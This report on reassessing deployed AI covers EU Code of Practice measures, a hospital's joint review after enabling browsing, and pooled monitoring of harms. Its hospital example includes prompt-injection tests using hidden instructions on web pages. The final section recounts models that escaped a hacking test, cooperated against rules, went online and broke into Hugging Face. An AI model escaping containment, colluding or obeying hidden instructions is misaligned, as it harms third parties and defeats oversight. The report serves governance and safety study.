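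Under Measure 1.2, developers run light tests, which may be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, stage of development, the computing power used in training, who has access, or what tools the model can use, and they have to explain their choice in their safety framework. If the tests, later monitoring or a serious incident give cause for concern, developers assess the model in more depth or repeat the full process of identifying the systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, developers add safeguards and start again. They do not have to redo the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

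Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws and frequent conversations with affected groups. Developers that build products on their own models must monitor the models inside those products. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

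Before release, a developer reports to the EU's AI Office why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires it to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 then requires an updated report if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples are:

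- One of the conditions that the developer stated in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so.
- Its use, or the way others build it into their systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, greatly improve testing methods, or suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

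When such an update follows from a deliberate change to a model, the developer must complete the update and a full reassessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The AI Office must receive each update, including a log of what changed and why, within five business days of confirmation.

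Under Measure 1.3, the developer must also review its safety framework at least every 12 months to check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the developer has followed it. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds for doubt. Without this review, a developer could carry out every reassessment correctly under rules that no longer suit its models.

A contract with a deployer could usefully copy the Code's requirement to finish reassessing before releasing a deliberate change, and its permission to keep results that still apply. However, the Code leaves "material" open to interpretation, and its reports go to the AI Office rather than to customers, although developers must publish summaries where necessary to address systemic risks. If a hospital group gives its assistant a new tool, this hardly changes the model's systemic risk, so the Code would probably not require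 the developer to reassess anything. The hospital group therefore needs its own reassessment cycle.

### When the hospital turns browsing on

One Monday, the hospital group's web team turns on web browsing with one click so that the model can look up pharmacies' opening hours. That night, an automatic check finds that the live settings differ from the approved ones and alerts the group's safety lead.

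The parties' shared record contains 12 findings, each with its validity conditions. Four of them are valid only while the model cannot browse the web, so they lapse once it can. The other eight remain valid. A lapsed finding may still be true, but nobody should rely on it until someone has tested it again.

| Lapsed finding | What browsing changes | Who retests it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives 5 harmful replies in 2,000 trials about medicines | The model can take advice from foreign or outdated pages | Hospital group: 2,000 new questions with browsing on |
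| Patients' details stay within the hospital group's and host's systems | The model may put them in a web search | Host and hospital group: inspect 500 test searches |
| The model follows the hospital group's leaflets on preparing for tests | It may prefer another hospital's instructions | Hospital group: 200 questions |
| Hostile instructions do not take over the assistant | They can now come from web pages as well as messages and uploads | Auditor: 300 pages with hidden instructions; the developer adds its own results |

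The eight remaining findings cover the host's deletion signal, the display of full replies on the website, the accuracy of the medicine lists, whose records the model can open, the model version, the stored conversations, the emergency switch that sends all messages to nurses, and the nurses' response times. Browsing doesn't directly change any of these, but it could increase the number of flagged messages, and the finding on response times is based on no more than 40 an hour. The hospital group can monitor the hourly count and retest if it passes 40.

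*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop favoured this kind of record for models of catastrophic risk. It would list each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, making it clear which assumptions to check when new information arrives. The experts considered this more feasible than testing a risk model against disasters that have not happened. The case for such a record is even stronger in a hospital, where some assumptions take minutes to check. Without a record of its assumptions, the hospital group would have to retest all 12 findings or guess which ones browsing affects.

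Someone who did not write the eight remaining findings should still ask whether browsing could make any of them false. The hospital group should also add browsing to its control diagram and look for new hazards, because no existing finding covers a reply that links to a fraudulent pharmacy.

Software can mark findings as lapsed, but people should decide whether to renew them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies after a system changes. It reports little direct evidence on automatically re-certifying systems that update continuously.

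### The joint review, step by step

Many lapses don't need a joint review. If one party can retest a finding and nobody else relies on it, a message to the others is enough. A joint review makes sense here because several parties hold evidence about the lapsed findings, and the auditor produced one of those findings.

The safety lead sends a **notice** on Tuesday morning to the developer, the host, the auditor and the head of nursing at each hospital. It lists what changed and when, which findings have lapsed, what the hospital group has restricted and when each party's written judgement is due. The auditor needs to know because other people may be relying on its finding about hostile instructions.

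The **interim restriction** should take effect at the same time. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five types of restriction that a developer can combine: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature, prohibiting a use, and shutting the model down. A deployer can do much the same within its own product. The hospital group removes a feature by turning browsing off, which restores a configuration that all 12 findings cover. But 90 replies about medicines went out while browsing was on, so nurses read those and contact any patient who received bad advice.

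Restrictions can be harder on customers when the developer imposes them. In a fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer limits requests to its model after agents built on it take part in a destabilisation campaign. It exempts safety-critical customers it approved in advance, and contacts other safety-critical customers about switching to another system. The limit lasts several months. A hospital should therefore ask for an exemption before it needs one, and keep enough nurses available to manage without the model. O'Brien and colleagues also want customer contracts to allow such restrictions. These measures don't work for a model whose weights are already public.

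The parties then pool their evidence, including logs, test questions and the model's answers, but not yet their conclusions. The hospital group finds 21 harmful replies in 2,000, compared with 5 before. The gap is just over three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. In 14 of the 21, the model had copied advice from a page written for another country. Six of the 500 searches contained a patient's name or date of birth, and 9 of the auditor's 300 hidden instructions worked. The model follows the hospital group's leaflets as well as before.

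Next, before any discussion, each party sends the chair a separate written judgement on whether each lapsed finding holds again, what the worst plausible harm is, and what evidence would change that party's mind.

The best example of this step is an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). Six reviewers read the case independently and wrote down their doubts before discussing it. Together, their notes contained many of the problems that the team later analysed in detail. At the end, the reviewers reread the notes and found a few significant points that they had never developed, such as the assumption that a model either can or cannot scheme. The chair of a joint review should also reread the first judgements before closing it. The evidence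 comes from a single review with no comparison group, but recording separate judgements takes little effort and makes it harder for the most confident person to set everyone's view.

The DeepMind review took about four person-months, which is far too much for a browsing feature. For a new tool, each party could take up to three days and write up to two pages. The parties could keep the longer procedure for a new model.

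The developer argues that browsing is safe enough because its own tests found few problems. The hospital group and the auditor disagree. Nobody has given a good reason to discount the worst results, so they still count. The decision is to allow browsing only for questions about opening hours and transport, and only on 20 approved websites. The hospital group's software will remove patients' details from searches and turn browsing off whenever a message mentions a medicine or a symptom.

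The record of a joint review contains the evidence, the versions tested, every party's judgement (including the developer's disagreement), the decision and the new validity conditions. It also lists who will monitor each condition. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic reviews certain decisions it has made since the previous report to use models internally, and asks whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned. A joint review could likewise start by rereading the last decision.

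Finally, someone who did not build the fix has to check that it worked. The hospital group runs another 2,000 questions about medicines and finds 6 harmful replies, close to the original 5. None of the next 500 searches contains patient details, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The auditor hides instructions in copies of the approved pages, and 8 of 300 still work. Limiting the model to approved sites has made an attack less likely, but the model is just as easy to manipulate if someone alters one of those pages, so the old finding about hostile instructions stays lapsed and the parties record the weakness as a known limit. After two weeks of real use, nurses also check a sample of messages for medicine questions that the software did not recognise.

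### How reassessment fails

Many triggers for reassessment fail because nobody has defined them precisely. Stelling and colleagues criticise a developer's framework under which monitoring results can lead to an updated safety case, because it gives too little detail on which results would require an update. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for a model's immediate successors within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises this limit because it is not tied to measurable criteria. The review also points out that the safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, while the developer is working to improve many of the skills behind them to make products more useful. Someone outside the product team should therefore watch for those abilities.

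A precise trigger is useless if the person watching for it has left or is too busy. The parties can test whether someone is still watching with a drill, in which the safety lead makes a harmless change to a setting and checks who notices.

Reassessment triggers that depend on someone sending a notice fail when updates are unannounced. A host might change its filter, or a developer might alter a safeguard, while the model's version number stays the same. The nightly questions are the hospital group's best protection, though small changes can be hard to distinguish from the model's normal variation in wording. Written policies change too. Anthropic put four versions of its safety policy into effect between late February and late May 2026, and another in July. It publishes a log of the changes, but a deployer whose assessment relies on the policy has to read it.

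Reviews can also become a routine that always ends in approval. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", a gradual rise in risk that can occur when developers judge a model by how much it adds to the risks already present. The same can happen if reviewers compare the results of each joint review only with those of the previous one. Suppose the number of harmful replies in 2,000 trials rises from 5 to 7, then 10, then 14. Each increase is smaller than one standard error, so reviewers could reasonably conclude each time that nothing has changed. But 14 is about two standard errors above 5, and the rate has nearly tripled. Reviewers should therefore compare every result with the first one as well as the previous one.

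A long run of approvals may mean that the system is good, or that the parties are missing faults. To check whether they are, the chair can occasionally add a known fault to the evidence, such as a dangerous reply marked as safe, and see whether anyone finds it. The chair must remove it before the parties make their decision.

The opposite problem is too many alarms. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may face more monitoring data than they can handle, and Brundage and colleagues advise auditors not to overreact to changes. Choosing alarm levels by calculation can partly solve this. Suppose a pharmacist reads 400 randomly chosen replies about medicines each week, which takes almost seven hours. At the current rate of 1 harmful reply in 400, the pharmacist will find one a week on average. The hospital group wants to know if the rate doubles.

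| Rule for starting a joint review | False alarms per year | Average time to notice a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more harmful replies in the weekly sample | About 4 | 3 weeks |
| 4 or more in the weekly sample | About 1 | 7 weeks |
| 3 or more, then 6 or more in an extra sample of 1,200 | About 1 every 3 years | 6 weeks |

These figures are based on the assumption that harmful replies occur independently of each other. The two-step rule is better than a threshold of four on both measures, but it requires about 20 hours of extra reading each time the weekly sample contains three or more harmful replies. While the pharmacist reads the extra sample, the hospital group can turn browsing off or have nurses check replies.

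According to *Towards Safe World Models*, each monitoring signal needs a specific response, such as looking again, slowing down, switching to a backup or stopping. If one night's test questions give unusual results, the hospital group could repeat the questions and hold a joint review only if the results persist. This matters more as the number of measures grows. With 30 independent measures that each give one false alarm a year, the safety lead would get a false alarm about every 12 days and would probably start to ignore the alarms.

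## Finding harms that do not show where the model is used

The hospital group's alarms all start with something its staff can see, such as a dangerous reply in the pharmacist's weekly sample. Many harms never appear in that sample. They affect people who did not use the model, or they are too rare, delayed or scattered for any single organisation to recognise. Finding them takes information from several organisations, and often from people with no connection to any of them.

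### Three kinds of data and who holds them

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information available after a model's release into three kinds. Integration data show which products and industries use a model, and how heavily. Application usage data show what people do with a product, and come from sources such as activity logs and user feedback. Impact and incident data describe the effects on people and society, including accidents and near misses. Hosts usually hold the integration data, and the companies that build products hold the application usage data. Nobody in the supply chain automatically receives the impact and incident data, which may be in hospital records, court files, surveys or newspapers.

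Stein and colleagues want governments to help link incident, usage and integration data. For example, a hospital admission for an overdose is incident data, but it becomes evidence about a model only when someone connects it to a conversation with that model. Integration data can then show how many other services run the same model.

In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still used this scheme, but they found little information about where companies use models. Researchers often had to piece it together from surveys, public registries and voluntary reports. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps for the US standards agency NIST, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One gap is employees' use of AI through personal accounts. If a nurse pastes a patient's question into a private chatbot account, the hospital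 group has no record of it.

### Harms that one organisation cannot see

When a recruiter uses a model to screen job applications, the recruiter gets a shorter list and has no reason to complain. Any discrimination falls on the applicants. Derek Mobley, an American job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging more than 100 rejections from employers that used its screening tools. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates. The case does not concern a frontier model, but it shows how an applicant can see rejections from many employers when each employer sees only its own. The victim can also be a company, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

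Other harms do fall on users, but too rarely for a deployer to notice a pattern. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 560,000 people. At the same rate, a clinic whose chatbot had 300 weekly users would see such a case about once every five weeks, and would probably attribute it to the patient's illness. The clinic might well be right, since OpenAI counted signs of a crisis whether or not ChatGPT had caused it. Only someone with data on far more cases could find out whether the model was making patients worse.

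A harm can also appear long after the conversation. In 2025 doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, he had spent three months using sodium bromide, which is toxic, in place of table salt. The doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. The man's conversation would presumably have looked like an ordinary question about diet in the company's records at the time.

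### The school strike in Minab

Some harms arise between systems that different organisations run, and some happen where outsiders cannot see any records. A missile strike in Iran may be an example of both. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that uses Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two, sometime between 2013 and 2016.

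According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an intelligence analyst reportedly flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the warning went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Military staff also relied heavily on Maven, apparently expecting it to identify outdated intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the military relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never guaranteed. The hospital group found the same kind of gap when it asked who guaranteed that a warning would reach the patient.

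People still disagree about whether AI contributed to the school strike at all. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the press account of over-reliance on Maven was wrong and human error was the likely cause. He also said that Palantir had since built AI to check more of the work outside its own part of the process, which seems sensible whoever was at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame the people who compile target lists. The compound was probably already on such a list, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

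Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also did not know what role Claude had played, if any. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He still thought that the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web rightly objects that nobody can know this without knowing how the military used the model. A developer that has no records of how its model was used should treat compliance with such a principle as an assumption in its risk assessment.

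Records may also be missing for reasons other than secrecy. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, warned in 2023 that offenders were using freely downloadable image models on their own computers to make child abuse images. No company had a log of those requests, and the charity found the images by looking where offenders shared them. In other cases, a company deletes the records. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla, whose medical transcription tool used OpenAI's Whisper model, erased the original audio for data safety reasons. Researchers had found that Whisper sometimes invents sentences, and without the recording, nobody can later check whether a patient said what the transcript contains.

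### Why ten deployers can miss five injuries a month

Suppose ten deployers, including the hospital group, each handle 100,000 conversations a month with the same model. On average, one in every 200,000 conversations leads to serious harm to a patient because the model confuses two medicines with similar names. A deployer raises an alert when it has three such cases in a month, because one or two could easily have another explanation.

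Each deployer can expect 100,000 / 200,000 = 0.5 cases a month. The actual number varies from month to month. If cases are independent of each other and the underlying rate stays constant, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each number. For an average of λ cases, the probability of exactly *k* cases is:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (with 0! equal to 1). When λ is 0.5, the probability of no cases is 60.7%, of one case 30.3% and of two cases 7.6%, which leaves 1.4% for three or more. The same formula gives the other results.

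| Who counts the cases | Average cases a month | Chance of an alert in a month | Average wait for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer | 0.5 | 1.4% | Almost 6 years |
| Ten deployers, each counting alone | 0.5 each | 13% for at least one alert | 7 months |
| Ten deployers with pooled reports | 5 | 88% | 5 weeks |
| The same pool, if only one case in five reaches it | 1 | 8% | 1 year |

The model injures five patients a month whether or not the deployers pool their reports. If five deployers each see one case, the injuries look like isolated accidents. Pooling the reports puts all five cases in one place, where they trigger an alert.

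The last row matters most because an injury can enter the pool only after somebody traces it to a deployer, and a patient may go to a different hospital or never mention the chatbot. If only one case in five is traced, the pool does worse than ten deployers who count alone but learn of every case. Deployers should therefore estimate how many injuries they are likely to hear about before they spend much on a shared database.

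Real cases may not be independent. If the confusion happens only with one deployer's prompt, that deployer will have all the cases and may notice them without help. Pooling is most useful for faults in the model itself, because these can affect every deployer at a similar rate.

### The cost in false alarms

Pooling also combines the deployers' mistaken reports, which makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose each of ten deployers receives one mistaken report every ten months on average, for example about a patient who misread a label and wrongly blamed the chatbot. If the model is safe and each deployer counts only its own reports, one of the ten will have a false alarm, with three reports in the same month, about once every 54 years. In the pool, mistaken reports average one a month, and three will arrive in the same month about once a year.

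The deployers could require more reports before raising an alert. In this table, mistaken reports also count towards the total, which makes an alert more likely when the harm is real. At a threshold of three reports, including them raises the chance of an alert only from 88% to 94% if every case reaches the pool. If one case in five does, it raises the chance from 8% to 32%, because on average half the reports are then mistaken.

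| Reports needed in a month | False alarms if the model is safe | Chance of an alert if the harm is real and every case reaches the pool | The same, if one case in five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 1 a year | 94% | 32% |
| 4 | About 1 every 4 years | 85% | 14% |
| 5 | About 1 every 23 years | 71% | 5% |

Four reports seems a reasonable threshold if tracing is good. If tracing is poor, no threshold works well, because one high enough to prevent most false alarms also misses most of the real problems. The deployers would do better to keep the threshold at three and have a pharmacist read the reports before anyone restricts the service. A false alarm then takes some hours of reading. Without that review, ten organisations might stop answering questions about medicines because of three misread labels.

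### Running a shared pool

A pool requires every deployer to count the same thing. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that definitions of an AI incident vary, especially on whether to include near misses. They also ask whether the same failure in many deployments is one incident or many. The calculation above has to count each injured patient once, even if both the hospital and the family doctor send a report. Deciding what to fix requires grouping all the patients affected by the same fault. The pool therefore needs two numbers, one for the injury and one for the suspected cause.

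The developer is the obvious organisation to run it, because it has a contract with each host or deployer and can change the model. But the developer also has the most to lose from an alert, so an auditor should at least receive the monthly totals, to prevent the developer from quietly explaining away a bad month. The sharing agreements described earlier mostly cover findings passed between two parties, so they would need a clause letting the recipient combine reports from different customers.

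Deployers cannot rely on the law to create the pool. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes a gap in the EU's AI Act. Deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents, but for the most powerful general-purpose models the duty falls only on the developer. The high-risk duties will not start before December 2027. California's SB 53 also requires reports, but Sidhu and colleagues describe it as mainly covering catastrophic risks, stolen model weights and loss of control. A patient taking the wrong medicine would not normally have to be reported.

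### Analysing usage without reading conversations

Developers can look for signs of harm in users' conversations with the model. Anthropic built a tool, Clio, that does this without showing analysts individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group without private details. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size.

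This works well for discovering an unexpected use, such as thousands of people asking a shopping assistant about drug doses, but badly for rare harms. Rao and colleagues cite Clio's creators on the trade-off between privacy and detail, and the example of the ten deployers suggests how much detail can be lost. Five injuries among a million conversations would probably fall below the minimum group size, which exists to stop analysts from seeing a handful of people. The analysis also covers only the conversation, so it cannot show that somebody later followed the advice and became ill.

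Stein and colleagues also mention that users could consent to donate their conversations to researchers. Researchers can read donated conversations in full, which helps them study how a failure happens. The conversations are less useful for estimating how often it happens, because people who volunteer may use AI differently from those who don't.

### Hearing from people who are not users

Automated monitoring misses many incidents even inside a company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the services, so the figure is weak evidence about injuries. But Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting harms with diffuse effects may depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

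Those people need to know that a model was involved and where to report harm. The hospital group could print both at the foot of each reply, with a telephone number that relatives and family doctors can use without an account. The reporting form should ask what happened and when, and leave the technical details to the hospital group. Hospitals could also ask patients with an unexplained poisoning whether they had followed advice from a chatbot, just as they ask about medicines. Doctors might have found the cause of the bromide case sooner if they had asked this.

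A reporting channel run by one deployer does little for a job applicant whom many employers have rejected. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could set up an ombudsman, an official who takes reports of AI harms from citizens. An ombudsman could compare complaints about different employers and notice that they all used the same model. The ombudsman would still not hear from applicants who never suspect that software rejected them, so employers would have to disclose its use. The ombudsman would also receive mistaken reports, since most rejected applicants cannot tell why they were rejected.

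### What incident databases can add

Several public databases collect reports of AI harms. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news stories for incidents. Readers can use these databases to connect failures at companies that have no contract with each other, and a deployer can look for problems with products similar to its own.

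Incident reports cover harms unevenly. Rao and colleagues report a complaint from workshop participants that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the reported events may be those that attract the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe. A patient taking the wrong painkiller, for example, usually does not make headlines the way a missile strike on a school does.

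News-fed databases can also repeat an error or count an event twice. The OECD monitor has at least two AI-generated entries on the Minab strike. *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from March, states that a targeting error by a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", killed 165 to 180 civilians. Nobody has established that. The explanation below the entry contradicts it by stating that no direct harm had occurred, apparently because the explanation concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), from June, more cautiously describes Claude as "reportedly involved" and puts the death toll at around 120 children. Someone counting entries would record two incidents with different death tolls. Deployers should treat a database entry as a reason to look for the original evidence.

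Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate. Twenty injuries would be alarming if they came from a million conversations, but might be fewer than a human adviser would cause if they came from ten billion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes tracking each type of harm as epidemiologists track a disease, from the first rare cases to rapid growth or a persistent problem that nobody has reduced. The paper acknowledges that this requires more precise dates and better data on exposure, meaning how many people use the systems. Hosts have much of the exposure data and could publish monthly totals by industry, although Stein and colleagues expect them to object that these figures would help competitors.

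### Tracing an output to a model

If nobody has usage records, investigators may still have the output. It may carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer adds to text or images so that software can recognise them later. Metadata, such as the time and device recorded in a file, can also help. Ziosi and colleagues include such methods under "model forensics" and want research on how regulators and auditors could use them to attribute responsibility for harms.

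For text, these methods are easy to defeat. Rao and colleagues cite research that found hostile users can easily remove watermarks, and someone who runs a downloaded model may be able to turn the watermark off. Without a watermark, the text is poor evidence of which model produced it. Hopkins and colleagues explain that different models can produce the same output, so an investigator cannot trace it to a unique source. Tracing becomes harder when one model's output becomes another's input or training data.

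Tracing also requires somebody to have the output. A rejected applicant never sees the model's score, and the families in Minab had nothing to examine. For an ordinary deployer, the easiest way to make replies traceable is to attach a reference number to each one. If a patient brings a printed answer to the emergency department, the deployer can use the number to look up the model version, the prompt and the filter rules.

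### The privacy objection

Wider monitoring has a serious drawback. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and relationships, and they may stop if they think strangers will read their questions. A patient too embarrassed to ask about an overdose can come to harm, and no monitoring system would record it.

Sidhu and colleagues cite studies in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. According to Rao and colleagues, even the times and details in an incident report could identify the user of an AI agent. They add that a company may be legally unable to share activity logs, either because the logs contain personal data that it cannot share without consent or because of its promises to business customers.

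These arguments are strong against a central store of conversations but much weaker against pooling injury reports. The ten deployers in the example needed only a monthly count of cases, with the model version and type of error. Each could count the cases in its own records and send the totals without any conversation leaving its systems. A count of one could still point to a particular patient at a small hospital, so only the organisation that runs the pool should see each deployer's figures.

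Harms that appear late make it harder to balance privacy against the need for evidence, because somebody has to keep a record until the harm appears. If a deployer deletes everything after 30 days, it will have nothing to examine when a patient falls ill after three months. The hospital group could delete the text early but keep the date, the versions and the general topic for two years. It could also let patients save their own copy of each conversation. Investigators would then know which system gave the advice, and could read the advice if the patient had saved a copy and agreed to share it. This protects privacy better than keeping every conversation, but some evidence would be lost.

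Neither pooling nor saved copies would help with classified use, where the customer controls all the records. People with security clearance would have to examine those records on the military's own systems and publish a conclusion that others could use. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could monitor AI on networks cut off from the outside, and Rao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a developer that sells to the military should state in its risk assessment that it has no evidence about such use, and should not count the absence of reports as evidence of safety.

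## How the parties coordinated in the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a safety test to measure how well some of its models could hack. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and companies publish AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, discovered the break-in but could not tell whose models were responsible. OpenAI knew that its models had misbehaved in tests, but did not connect this with Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

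### Who knew what, and when

The dates for events inside OpenAI come from its technical report of 26 August, and those for events at Hugging Face come mainly from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, OpenAI's agents communicated with each other and went online when neither was allowed | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
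| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm during a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | The security team shut the service down and rebuilt it, without knowing the significance of the earlier signs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
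| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access; OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement | Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knew of OpenAI's role |
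| 19 July | An alarm revealed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch | Both companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports | The public learned how OpenAI's staff had handled the early signs |

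*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report of 24 July by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, gives a later date for the first contact between the companies, about 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people. That is probably the date of the first conversation about OpenAI's role, since the message of 17 July was a customer's question. The report also says that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. OpenAI responded that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. Its own technical report later confirmed the main point, that OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

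OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release" and credited the company's security team with discovering the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, the company added that the model was a research prototype never intended for release. The security team had noticed the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but it needed Hugging Face to connect that attack to the Hugging Face breach. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

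### Signs that did not reach the right people

The team that saw agents breaking the rules in late May had more than six weeks to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Hugging Face would also have benefited from a warning. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated training tasks used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone there noticed the credential use at the time.

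Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the staff who investigated the alarm judged it unnecessary to stop the test. The decision on 27 June is understandable, because an alarm about hacking during a hacking test can look like proof that the test is working. It is harder to defend because the staff had also found that the agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended.

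OpenAI reacted much more strongly on 5 July. It took the affected service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. The next day, it told JFrog about the flaw the agents had used in JFrog's software. The leaders in charge of the response did not realise that the agents had been cooperating, although other staff had seen this in May and June. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

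The report to JFrog was quick because software companies have an established procedure for disclosing flaws. OpenAI apparently had no equally clear procedure for reporting alarming behaviour by its own agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report published the same day uses the weaker word "could".

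### Tests without monitoring

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. The company ran it on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that make its products refuse dangerous hacking requests. This was reasonable, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. Monitoring, however, would have let staff see what the models were doing without stopping them from attempting the tasks.

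OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is plausible but probably too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitoring's detection of such behaviour. An earlier alert might not have stopped the attack, since staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

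### A victim that could not identify the attacker

Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of Hugging Face's tools raised signals during the attack, but the company did not connect the signals or treat them seriously enough. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

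In its disclosure, Hugging Face considered two explanations: the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, or was using an open-weight model without restrictions. It did not mention the actual explanation, a developer's own test. Hugging Face did have a clue, the name of an OpenAI server, which had appeared in its investigation and which it reported to OpenAI on 20 July. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone had recognised it.

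Hugging Face accused nobody during the week it did not know who was behind the attack, but a less careful victim might have blamed the wrong company or country. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

Hugging Face also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Hugging Face published on 27 July 2026, describes this work. Schneier quotes its summary, which reports about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking tests.

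OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for security teams. Other organisations that might need such access should arrange it before an attack, or follow Hugging Face's advice and have a capable model ready on their own machines.

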